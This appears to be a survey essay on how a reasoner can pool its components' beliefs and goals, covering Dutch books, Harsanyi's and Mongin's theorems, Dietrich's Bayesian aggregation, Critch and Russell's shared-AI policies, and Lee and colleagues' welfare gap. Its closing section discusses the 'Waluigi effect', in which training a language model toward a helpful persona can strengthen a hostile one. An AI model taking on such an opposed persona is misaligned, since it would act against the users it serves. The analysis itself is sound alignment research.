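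Easwaran and Stern reply that it depends on whether the parties share a goal and can coordinate. If the couple are shopping for dinner, and one buys food for a picnic while the other buys ingredients for a roast by the fire, they waste money even though no bookie is involved. They should have settled on one view of the weather. Easwaran and Stern contrast the couple with two mathematicians in 1965, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad, who are each confident of half of the solution to a famous problem. If the Cold War prevents them from communicating, they are unlucky, but they have not made a mistake by failing to combine what they know.

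The parts of one reasoner usually meet both conditions. They draw on the same resources, and the reasoner can store weights or exchange messages between modules. Modules that can't communicate before a decision don't meet the second condition, and subagents with goals of their own may not meet the first. When limits on communication make full coherence impossible, Easwaran and Stern recommend getting as close to it as possible. That is also reasonable advice for a reasoner that lacks the resources to pool jointly, since prices that add up to 0.99 expose it to a loss of 0.01 per set of shares, compared with 0.10 for prices that add up to 0.90.

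The case against question-by-question geometric pooling holds even if no one bets. The least-squares repair brings the pooled prices closer to the truth whatever the weather, so by the Brier score the original prices were needlessly inaccurate. Incoherent prices can also distort ordinary decisions. Suppose a heated shelter is worth 1 in any weather and costs 0.95. A reasoner that adds up the shelter's value in rain, snow and dry weather, weighted by prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, will value it at 0.90 and turn it down.

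The argument is weaker for claims that may never be settled. Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices add up to less than the price of "φ or ψ". A bettor could buy φ and ψ and sell "φ or ψ". But if someone proves "φ or ψ" and nobody ever finds out which is true, the bettor has to pay out on "φ or ψ" and may never collect on φ or ψ. *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments*, a forum post, concludes that the argument then requires only that the separate prices add up to no more than the combined one. The weather reasoner's prices of 0.4 for rain, 0.4 for snow and 0.9 for wet weather would pass this test, but they fail the ordinary one, which applies because tomorrow's weather will settle every bet.

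Avoiding Dutch books is also a low standard. Russell and colleagues describe a rule that keeps a fixed prior and only deletes the outcomes that the components have ruled out. This rule commutes with updating, so it avoids Dutch books over time. But the whole's forecast wouldn't change even if all the components went from thinking snow unlikely to thinking it nearly certain.

Coherent prices can also be badly wrong. When A and B share a satellite image, the multiplicative pool counts it twice and prices dry weather at about 0.01 instead of the correct 0.04. The prices of snow and dry weather still add up to 1, so nobody can guarantee a profit by trading at them. But a bettor who knew about the shared image could buy shares in dry weather for about a quarter of what they are worth on average.

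## Combining beliefs when the components also have goals

A reasoner's actions depend on its goals as well as its beliefs, and its components may disagree about both. If it pools their beliefs with one rule and their goals with another, and chooses the option that then looks best, it will sometimes choose one option when every component prefers another. Unlike Lee, Kondor and Ngo's framework, the theories below represent beliefs and goals separately.

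### Harsanyi's theorem

A utility function can represent goals of any kind, not just a desire for money, by giving each outcome a number. For each option, an *expected-utility maximizer* multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all have the same beliefs. Suppose that every component is an expected-utility maximizer, that the whole is one too, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Harsanyi added one condition, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes as the "indifference" version of the Pareto principle. If every component is indifferent between two options, the whole must be indifferent too. It follows that the whole's utility function is a weighted sum of the components':

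U(x) = a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b

To see why, suppose there are two components and each option is plotted as a point, with its expected utility for the first component on one axis and for the second on the other. Both components are indifferent between options at the same point, so the whole must be too, and its valuation depends only on the point. A coin toss between two options lies halfway between their points, and the whole, as an expected-utility maximizer, must value it halfway between its values for the two options. Other odds give weighted averages in the same way, so the whole's valuation must be a linear function of the two coordinates.

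The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and some can even be negative if the only requirement is that the whole be indifferent between two options whenever every component is. If the whole must also prefer any option that one component prefers and no component opposes, all the weights are positive.

### What happens when beliefs differ

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993; journal publication 1995) showed that this result does not hold when the components also have different beliefs. Suppose there are two components with different probabilities, and neither one's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. If the whole is an expected-utility maximizer and prefers whatever both components prefer, it must have exactly the beliefs and goals of one of them, which Mongin calls a dictator.

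Suppose we strengthen the condition slightly, so that the whole must also prefer an option when one component prefers it and the other is indifferent. Even a dictator then fails, because a copy of the first component would be indifferent whenever the first was, even if the second had a preference. So no expected-utility maximizer can satisfy the stronger condition.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a short algebraic proof. By the same reasoning as before, the whole's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities, but each component now calculates its own with its own probabilities. Let some neutral outcome have a utility of zero for everyone. First consider an option that produces outcome c for certain:

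U(c) = a₁U₁(c) + a₂U₂(c)

Now consider an option that produces c in state s and the neutral outcome in every other state:

P(s)U(c) = a₁P₁(s)U₁(c) + a₂P₂(s)U₂(c)

Multiplying the first equation by P(s) and subtracting the second gives

a₁[P(s) − P₁(s)]U₁(c) + a₂[P(s) − P₂(s)]U₂(c) = 0

This has to hold for every state and outcome. Since U₁ and U₂ are not multiples of each other, both terms must be zero. So either a₁ is zero or the whole shares the first component's beliefs, and either a₂ is zero or it shares the second's. The two components' beliefs differ, so the whole can't share both, and one of the weights must be zero. That leaves the other component as dictator.

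With more components, the theorem holds only if they are more diverse. If no component's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the whole must take its goals from a single component. If the utility functions are independent in a similar sense, it must take its beliefs from a single component. There are exceptions when neither condition holds. Suppose two components have the same goals but give rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while a third has different goals and gives 0.5. A whole that gives 0.5 and sums all three utility functions respects every unanimous preference.

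### Agreeing to a duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which it seems wrong to require respect for every unanimous preference. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting, and both prefer the duel.

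The two men can't both be right to be so confident of winning the duel. With equal weights, the linear and geometric pools give each man a 0.5 chance of winning, and so does the multiplicative pool with an even prior. At that probability, each man's expected utility from the duel is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so any weighted average of their expected utilities is also −2. A combined agent that pools beliefs and goals separately would therefore call off the duel, although both men want it.

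*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement on a choice among people whose beliefs and goals conflict. Its example is a plan to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poorer country want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough people and products to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group's reasons count against the other's. Mongin argues that a preference carries weight only through the reasons behind it, so this agreement gives an outside observer no reason to favour or oppose the bridge.

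Suppose A gives rain a probability of 0.8, B gives it 0.1, and both want the same prize. Both would rather give the prize to A if it rains and to B if it doesn't than the reverse. Mongin shows that under the standard theory of expected utility, two people always have infinitely many agreements like this if their probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order.

One response is to give up unanimity about options and keep it only for values. The reasoner pools beliefs and utilities separately, then uses the results to compare options. Mongin cautiously prefers this approach, because people may have the final say about what they value but not about what is true. Beliefs and values can't be fully separated, though, since a hole in the ozone layer, for example, seems bad only to someone who knows some science. Mudekereza also wants to settle beliefs separately, and warns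 that a planner who ignores how people formed their beliefs may approve trades that lose money overall.

### Respecting agreement about probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity condition. The whole still maximizes expected utility, but it has to respect the components' unanimous indifference between two options only when they agree on the probability of every event that affects those options. The weaker condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

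They prove that the whole's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the components' utility functions, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. This is a linear pool if none of the weights are negative, which requires a slightly stronger condition. The proof assumes that any event can be divided into parts of any smaller probability, as if each component could also watch a roulette wheel with infinitely fine divisions.

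The result for values is Harsanyi's theorem, since the components agree on the relevant probabilities. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition mentions only preferences. Suppose every component gives some event a probability of one half. They are all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the whole must be indifferent too and give the event one half. Now suppose each component considers events F and G equally likely, but the whole considers F more likely. There is an event that every component and the whole place halfway in probability between F and "not G". Every component gives this event one half, but the whole gives it more, which is a contradiction. The whole's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the components' probabilities for that event, and the assumption about dividing events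 makes the dependence linear.

One can also restrict unanimity the other way, to cases where the components agree about the value of the relevant outcomes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports that this also leads to weighted averages of beliefs, even if each component has a set of probability distributions instead of one.

But people can also agree about a probability by accident. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of only 0.1 to the claim that the number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears both reports can infer that both drew white, which makes the claim certain. Gilboa and colleagues' condition still requires the whole to give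 it a probability of 0.1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of case "complementary ignorance". Geometric pooling over the four possible pairs of draws gives the right answer here, as it does in the example where two people each saw one of two coin tosses.

### Requiring the whole to update by Bayes' rule

Dietrich (2021) objects in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a linear pool with fixed weights is rational only at a single moment. Dietrich changes the duel to show this. The first man still assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, but the second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, because he doesn't mind dying. Either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins only if he is stronger. His probabilities for these three cases are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second man's are 0.15, 0.15 and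 0.70.

Then both men learn that the second has no better weapon. With equal weights on beliefs and values, the duel's expected utility for the whole is:

| | Before the news | After: update, then pool | After: pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric pool of beliefs | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The linear whole plans to allow the duel if it learns that there is no better weapon. When it does learn this, it pools the men's updated beliefs and calls the duel off. The geometric whole carries out its plan.

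Dietrich requires the whole to be an expected-utility maximizer and adds three conditions:

- When all the components learn the same fact, the whole must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and keep its values.
- The whole must respect unanimous indifference, but only when the components have identical beliefs about everything.
- Small changes in the components' preferences must never cause jumps in the whole's.

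If the components' values stay fixed, the only rules that meet these conditions take a weighted sum of utilities and a geometric pool of beliefs. A component can have a large weight in the sum and a small weight in the pool, or the reverse. If the values change too, the weights may depend on the values but never on the beliefs.

The values part again comes from Harsanyi's theorem. Updating never changes the whole's values, and a series of updates can connect any set of beliefs to one on which all the components agree, where the theorem applies. For beliefs, ruling out all but two states leaves the whole's odds between those two unchanged, so these odds can depend only on the components' odds between the same two states. Odds also multiply, so the odds of rain to snow times the odds of snow to dry weather equal the odds of rain to dry weather. A continuous rule that fits both facts must multiply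 powers of the components' odds, and the powers must sum to 1 to preserve a distribution that all the components share. The argument requires at least three states. With only two, any fact that rules one out settles which is true, so linear pooling also passes the test.

The drawback is that the whole can reject a shared preference even when its components agree on the relevant probabilities, as it does when it overpays for a share in dry weather. Dietrich replies that such agreement may be "indirectly spurious". For example, everyone might believe that leaving the European Union would harm Britain's economy, some because they think government advisers predicted harm and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. This is a reasonable defence when the reasons conflict, but a whole that always overrules such agreements will also overrule some sound ones.

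Another problem is that the geometric pool depends on the list of states. Dietrich answers that an ideal agent would have one fixed, complete list. Real people also revise their old probabilities when they think of new possibilities, so even a linear pool of their opinions would shift.

The criticism of linear pooling again doesn't apply to a reasoner that stores its belief weights and updates them by Bayes' rule. The first man gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. The duel is then worth 0.08 by either route. Such a reasoner has fixed goals, updates correctly and still meets the condition of Gilboa and colleagues at every moment. If the components are rival hypotheses, this seems to me a better solution than geometric pooling.

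### Giving more influence to better predictors

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) keeps the full unanimity condition but applies it only once, before the reasoner has observed anything. The paper considers people, companies or countries that might share an AI system. These owners choose a *policy*, which specifies what the system will do after every possible series of observations. The policy must be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another, when each owner judges by its own beliefs and goals.

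If the owners can also choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], for some starting weights. Each expected utility is a sum over the possible observations o, and the policy can treat each observation separately. After seeing o, the system should therefore maximize

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

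Each owner's weight has been multiplied by the probability that owner gave to what happened. Kelly bettors' wealth changes in the same way, but here the weights also apply to the owners' goals.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gives a whole cake a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They start with equal weights. If the cake is red, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob after rescaling. The robot's options then have these values:

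| | Alice gets it all | They share it | Bob gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the colour is known | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Red cake | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green cake | 3 | 20 | 27 |

So Alice gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. In effect, they have bet on the colour. Before the colour is known, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing. No robot with fixed weights can offer both 27. Such a robot always shares the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise always gives it to the same person.

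The robot doesn't act on every disagreement. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the cake would be worth 18, less than sharing it, so the robot would still share.

Under this policy, the cake produces a total utility of 30 instead of 40, whatever the colour. The same policy would lead a reasoner made of the two original duellists to let them fight, because each expects to gain 0.10. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade between people with different tastes is fine, because tastes can't be wrong, but that incompatible beliefs mean somebody may be mistaken. They would count unanimity only if a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test, because Alice should prefer it to sharing only if the probability of red is above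 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The duel also fails, because each man would need a better than 5/6 chance of winning.

Critch and Russell partly anticipate this objection by assuming that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Modules that can share their evidence should do so first, because that may remove the disagreement and the reason to bet.

### Fixed aims and changing aims

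A whole that follows Dietrich's rule is a coherent agent in the ordinary sense. It has one set of beliefs and one set of goals, and evidence changes only the beliefs. The same is true of a linear pool with stored belief weights and fixed value weights. Both would share the cake whatever its colour, because Alice's correct prediction of the colour is no reason to care more about whether she eats.

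Critch and Russell's robot starts by weighting Alice's and Bob's interests equally, but halfway through it gives Alice's nine times the weight of Bob's. Such a shift could be unwelcome in a single mind. Suppose one component cares about speed and another about safety, and they start with equal influence. If the safety component assigns each of ten successive observations half the probability that the speed component does, its influence falls to about a thousandth of the other's. Its poor forecasts are a good reason to distrust its beliefs, but they don't make safety less important.

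The robot is still consistent in another sense, because it never departs from its initial policy. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be best for a single agent that doesn't know which owner's model of the world is true. This agent would start with probabilities w₁ and w₂ for the two models, update them by Bayes' rule, and care about Alice's utility if her model is true and Bob's if his is. Its beliefs form a reweighted linear pool, and its goals stay fixed as it updates the probability that it is in the world where Alice's goals are the ones that count.

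This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, which assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state. Mongin shows that the paradox disappears without this assumption, since the whole can add up the components' expected utilities. But then we can no longer infer the whole's beliefs and values separately from its choices. A weight of 0.5 on Alice could mean that her model has an even chance of being true, or that her interests count for half, because only the product of probability and importance affects what the robot does. With a stricter theory that separates beliefs from values, Mongin finds that dictatorship returns for states in which the components' values are diverse enough.

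### Should a coalition maximize expected utility?

Ngo doubts that a coalition should be an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to the amount they get. A coalition that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to who gets it. It can never prefer sharing, even if both would like the coalition to be fair. They could toss a coin to decide whose goals to adopt, but an expected-utility maximizer can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have an incentive to break the agreement.

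Ngo also points out that the components would have to report their own utilities, and might lie. He would rather they bargain over a way of making decisions that gives each an incentive to cooperate. A familiar example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

A commenter replied that efficient merging necessarily produces the result Ngo wants to avoid. If a merger between two AI systems isn't Pareto-optimal, another merger would be better for at least one and worse for neither, so they should choose that instead. The commenter argued that the Pareto-optimal mergers are the ones that produce an expected-utility maximizer, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Another commenter added that if Alice values cake in proportion to the amount, she should be happy with a deal that gives each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. She might get nothing half the time,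 but more than twice as much the other half.

Ngo accepted the second point for ideal bargainers, but replied that such a deal would encourage each side to exaggerate how hard it is to supply, and to leave once it learned it would get no more cake. Outsiders could also influence the coalition by offering it lower prices on condition that the side they favored got the benefit.

If the components share their beliefs, know each other's goals and can make binding commitments, the argument from efficiency is sound and close to Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, Critch and Russell's result applies, and efficient merging produces a maximizer only in the wider sense, with goals that depend on whose model is true rather than fixed weights on the components' goals. Ngo cites Critch's work, which began with *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), as support for coalitions whose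 members bet their influence on their predictions. But Critch and Russell acknowledge that their policy works only if the owners remain willing to honour it, and Bob has little reason to do so once the cake turns out to be red and he has lost his bet.

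## Would each component gain by joining?

A coalition is more stable if every member does better inside it than alone. Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) work out when components can form such a coalition, treating each component's distribution as both its beliefs and its goals. They find that all the components can gain at once under the geometric pool, but never under the linear pool. This result depends on treating the distributions as goals, and the linear pool does better if they are forecasts.

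### The welfare gap

If outcome x happens, component i's welfare is log Pᵢ(x), the logarithm of the probability it gave to x. With natural logarithms, an outcome it gave 0.70 has a welfare of −0.36, and one it gave 0.001 has a welfare of −6.91. A component acting alone brings about outcomes at random with the probabilities in its own distribution Pᵢ. In a group, the pooled distribution P sets those probabilities instead. The *welfare gap* is the resulting change in the component's expected welfare:

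Δᵢ = Σₓ P(x) log Pᵢ(x) − Σₓ Pᵢ(x) log Pᵢ(x)

The component gains by joining if Δᵢ is positive. Lee and colleagues rewrite the gap using entropy, H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x), which measures how spread out a distribution is, and the relative entropy D(P‖Pᵢ):

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ)

Relative entropy is never negative, so a component can gain only if the pooled distribution is more concentrated than its own.

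One argument for the geometric pool is that averaging the components' welfare means averaging their log probabilities. Another is that it lets each component veto outcomes. A linear pool amounts to picking one component at random and letting it decide everything, which can be very bad for the others.

### An evening that suits both

Suppose two components of one person's mind, C and D, have different tastes in how to spend an evening.

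| | Dinner at home | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component C | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Component D | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Geometric pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Acting alone, C has an expected welfare of

0.70 × (−0.357) + 0.299 × (−1.207) + 0.001 × (−6.908) = −0.618

This value rises to −0.531 under the geometric pool, a gain of 0.087, and falls to −1.467 under the linear pool, a loss of 0.85. The figures for D are the same.

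C loses so much under the linear pool because there is now a 15% chance of a concert, which C strongly opposes. The geometric pool makes both films and concerts unlikely, since each has an opponent, and moves most of their probability to dinner.

The gain depends on listing films and concerts separately. If the reasoner merged them into "going out", C and D would have identical distributions, 0.70 for dinner and 0.30 for going out. The pooled distribution would be the same, so neither would gain.

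### When everyone can gain

Under the linear pool, the components can't all gain. The weighted average of their welfare gaps is

Σᵢ wᵢΔᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P) − Σᵢ wᵢD(P‖Pᵢ)

The average of different distributions has higher entropy than the distributions do on average, so the first two terms add up to less than zero. The last term is never positive, so the average gap is negative and at least one component must lose.

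With only two outcomes, the geometric pool fails too. If component i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log[xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)]

A component that favours the first outcome gains only if the pool gives that outcome more probability than the component does. The geometric pool of two different opinions always lies between them. If two components give the first outcome 0.6 and 0.9, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.786, so the first component gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.25. If two components favour different outcomes, both lose.

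With three or more outcomes, every component can gain. Lee and colleagues prove this with components that are almost certain of the same outcome. Each also gives a small probability ε to its own private outcome and a far smaller probability to the other components' private outcomes. Geometric pooling makes the probabilities of all the private outcomes far smaller than ε. This reduces the entropy by roughly ε × log(1/ε), while the relative entropy is only of order ε. When ε is small enough, the entropy reduction is larger, so every component gains. The construction works for any weights, as long as no component has all the weight. C and D are a less extreme version of it.

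Some components can't all gain whatever the weights. In the weather example, A gives rain 0.8 and the other outcomes 0.1 each, so its gap is

Δ = [P(rain) − 0.8] × log 8

A gains only if the pooled probability of rain is above 0.8, and B gains only if the pooled probability of snow is above 0.8. These conditions can't both hold. With equal weights, each loses 0.78 under the geometric pool and 0.73 under the linear pool, so the geometric pool isn't always better by this measure. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for any number of components that each favour a different outcome strongly enough.

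Suppose a designer makes several copies of a distribution and changes each one very slightly, so that they still pool to the original. This won't produce a coalition in which every copy gains. To a first approximation, the copies' weighted gains and losses add up to zero, so if some copies gain, others lose.

### Gains that don't reach the parts

Ngo wants a theory that applies at every scale, and the geometric pool partly provides one. If a component is itself a geometric pool of smaller components, we can replace it with them and divide its weight in proportion to their weights within it, without changing the overall pool. But even if the component gains by joining, its smaller components may not.

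For example, C could be the equal-weight geometric pool of two parts, C₁ and C₂. C₁ gives dinner, film and concert probabilities of about 0.189, 0.808 and 0.003, so it mostly favours a film. C₂ gives them about 0.959, 0.041 and 0.0001. C gains 0.087 by joining D, but both of its parts lose. C₁ loses 1.23 because C and D together almost always have dinner at home. C₂ loses 0.15, mainly because the chance of a concert rises from about 0.0001 to 0.024.

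Lee and colleagues prove that a split like this can turn any coalition in which every member gains into one in which some member loses, without changing what the coalition does. Every member still gains if the parts are all close enough to the original component. But the theory gives no general guarantee for parts with very different goals, whose agreement matters most. Whether a coalition benefits all its members therefore depends on how finely one divides it. Lee and colleagues leave open when a component's parts will gain along with it.

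### Concentration without cooperation

In the evening example, the gain comes from concentrating probability on what both components already favour most. C could do this without D by squaring its own probabilities and rescaling them. It would then give dinner 0.846 and a film 0.154, and by the same measure it would gain 0.13, more than it gains by joining D. A positive welfare gap is therefore weak evidence that two components benefit from each other's probabilities. The geometric pool is also not the best arrangement for C and D even by the theory's own standard, since each would gain 0.26 if dinner were certain.

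Lee and colleagues use the same effect in one of their proofs, where a component gains by joining a more extreme version of itself. It also explains why their result for two outcomes depends on the weights summing to 1. With an even prior, the multiplicative pool combines 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.931, and both components gain.

Adding the entropy of the distribution to a component's welfare would remove the reward for concentration. The change in welfare from joining would then be exactly −D(P‖Pᵢ), which is never positive, so no component could gain from any pool. Lee and colleagues show that the geometric pool minimizes the weighted average of D(P‖Pᵢ). This makes it the best compromise by this standard, but every component whose distribution changes still loses welfare.

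### Wishes and forecasts

The welfare gap evaluates the component's log probabilities using the pooled distribution. This makes sense if the component wants certain outcomes and the pool determines how often they happen. A forecaster would do the reverse, and use its own beliefs to judge how accurate the pool will be. It would compare the expected log score of P with that of Pᵢ, and the difference can never favour the pool:

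Σₓ Pᵢ(x) log[P(x) ÷ Pᵢ(x)] ≤ Σₓ Pᵢ(x) × [P(x) ÷ Pᵢ(x) − 1] = 1 − 1 = 0

The inequality holds because log t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. A component therefore expects any pool that differs from its own distribution to be less accurate.

The same is true of other proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports the distribution it actually believes. Pérez Carballo describes the corresponding requirement on rational belief as a kind of immodesty, since every coherent set of probabilities must assign itself a better expected score than it assigns any alternative.

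Reading the distributions as forecasts also reverses the order of the two pools in the evening example:

| Change for C, and equally for D | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| If the distributions are wishes | +0.087 | −0.85 |
| If the distributions are forecasts | −0.54 | −0.20 |

In general, the linear pool is the best compromise between forecasts in the sense that it minimizes the weighted average of D(Pᵢ‖P), the components' expected extra log loss. An appendix by Lee and colleagues proves this. *Scoring Rules and Epistemic Compromise* (2011) similarly argues that two people who disagree should choose the probabilities that maximize the average of their expected scores. If they share a proper scoring rule, the result is the linear pool, because averaging their expected scores is the same as taking the expected score under their averaged distribution, and under a proper rule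 that distribution itself has the highest expected score. If they use different scoring rules, the compromise may be something else.

A component can still have a good reason to join, because hearing other opinions may change its own. Suppose it gives snow a probability of 0.5 and is about to hear a well-calibrated report, which is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. It expects a log loss of 0.69 if it ignores the report and 0.61 if it adopts the reported probability. The proof above shows only that a component can't expect to gain by replacing its current forecast with a different fixed one.

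The forecasting reading is right for a module that predicts the weather. If C and D were forecasts of rain, snow and hail, the geometric pool would raise the probability of rain from 0.70 to 0.953, but that wouldn't make it rain more often. An increase that large would need separate evidence, which the welfare gap doesn't measure. The first reading is more reasonable for drives that jointly control what a person does, because the pooled distribution changes how often the person stays at home.

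Lee and colleagues partly justify their measure by noting that developers train language models with the log score. But that training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that other people wrote, which fits interpreting its probabilities as forecasts. Interpreting them as wishes becomes more reasonable once the model is writing, because its probabilities then determine which words appear.

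Many components have both forecasts and wishes, and the paper's framework also allows a component's welfare to differ from its log probabilities. The paper proves that everyone can gain in this setting too. Its example is a circle of components in which each expects one outcome but wants the outcome that the next component expects. Suppose there are three components, and each gives the outcome it expects 0.9 and the others 0.05. An equal-weight geometric pool gives every outcome 1/3, so the probability of the outcome each component wants rises from 0.05 to 1/3. This gives all three a real chance of getting what they want if the pool controls what happens, but only makes them more optimistic if the pool is just a forecast.

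### Opposed personas

The paper applies the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit a hostile persona. Suppose a model is a geometric pool of personas, and training gives more weight to a benevolent one, "Luigi". Lee and colleagues prove that if the model's overall behaviour must stay close to what it was, and no persona aligned with Luigi loses weight, then at least one opposed persona must gain weight. They also prove that drawing out an opposed persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change to the model. This requires the opposed persona to add a new way of controlling those outcomes. Both results are approximations for small changes, and the first doesn't apply if training can change the model's behaviour by more.

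Lee and colleagues caution that this analysis does not identify a mechanism in any particular model, and that the personas need not correspond to anything a person could recognize or locate inside one. Another of their theorems shows that a model's probabilities alone don't determine its components, because any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the geometric pool of infinitely many different sets of components. For example, C and D pool to 0.953, 0.024 and 0.024, but so do a component that is indifferent among the three outcomes and one that is almost certain of dinner. C and D both gain by joining, but in the second pair the indifferent component gains nothing and the other loses.
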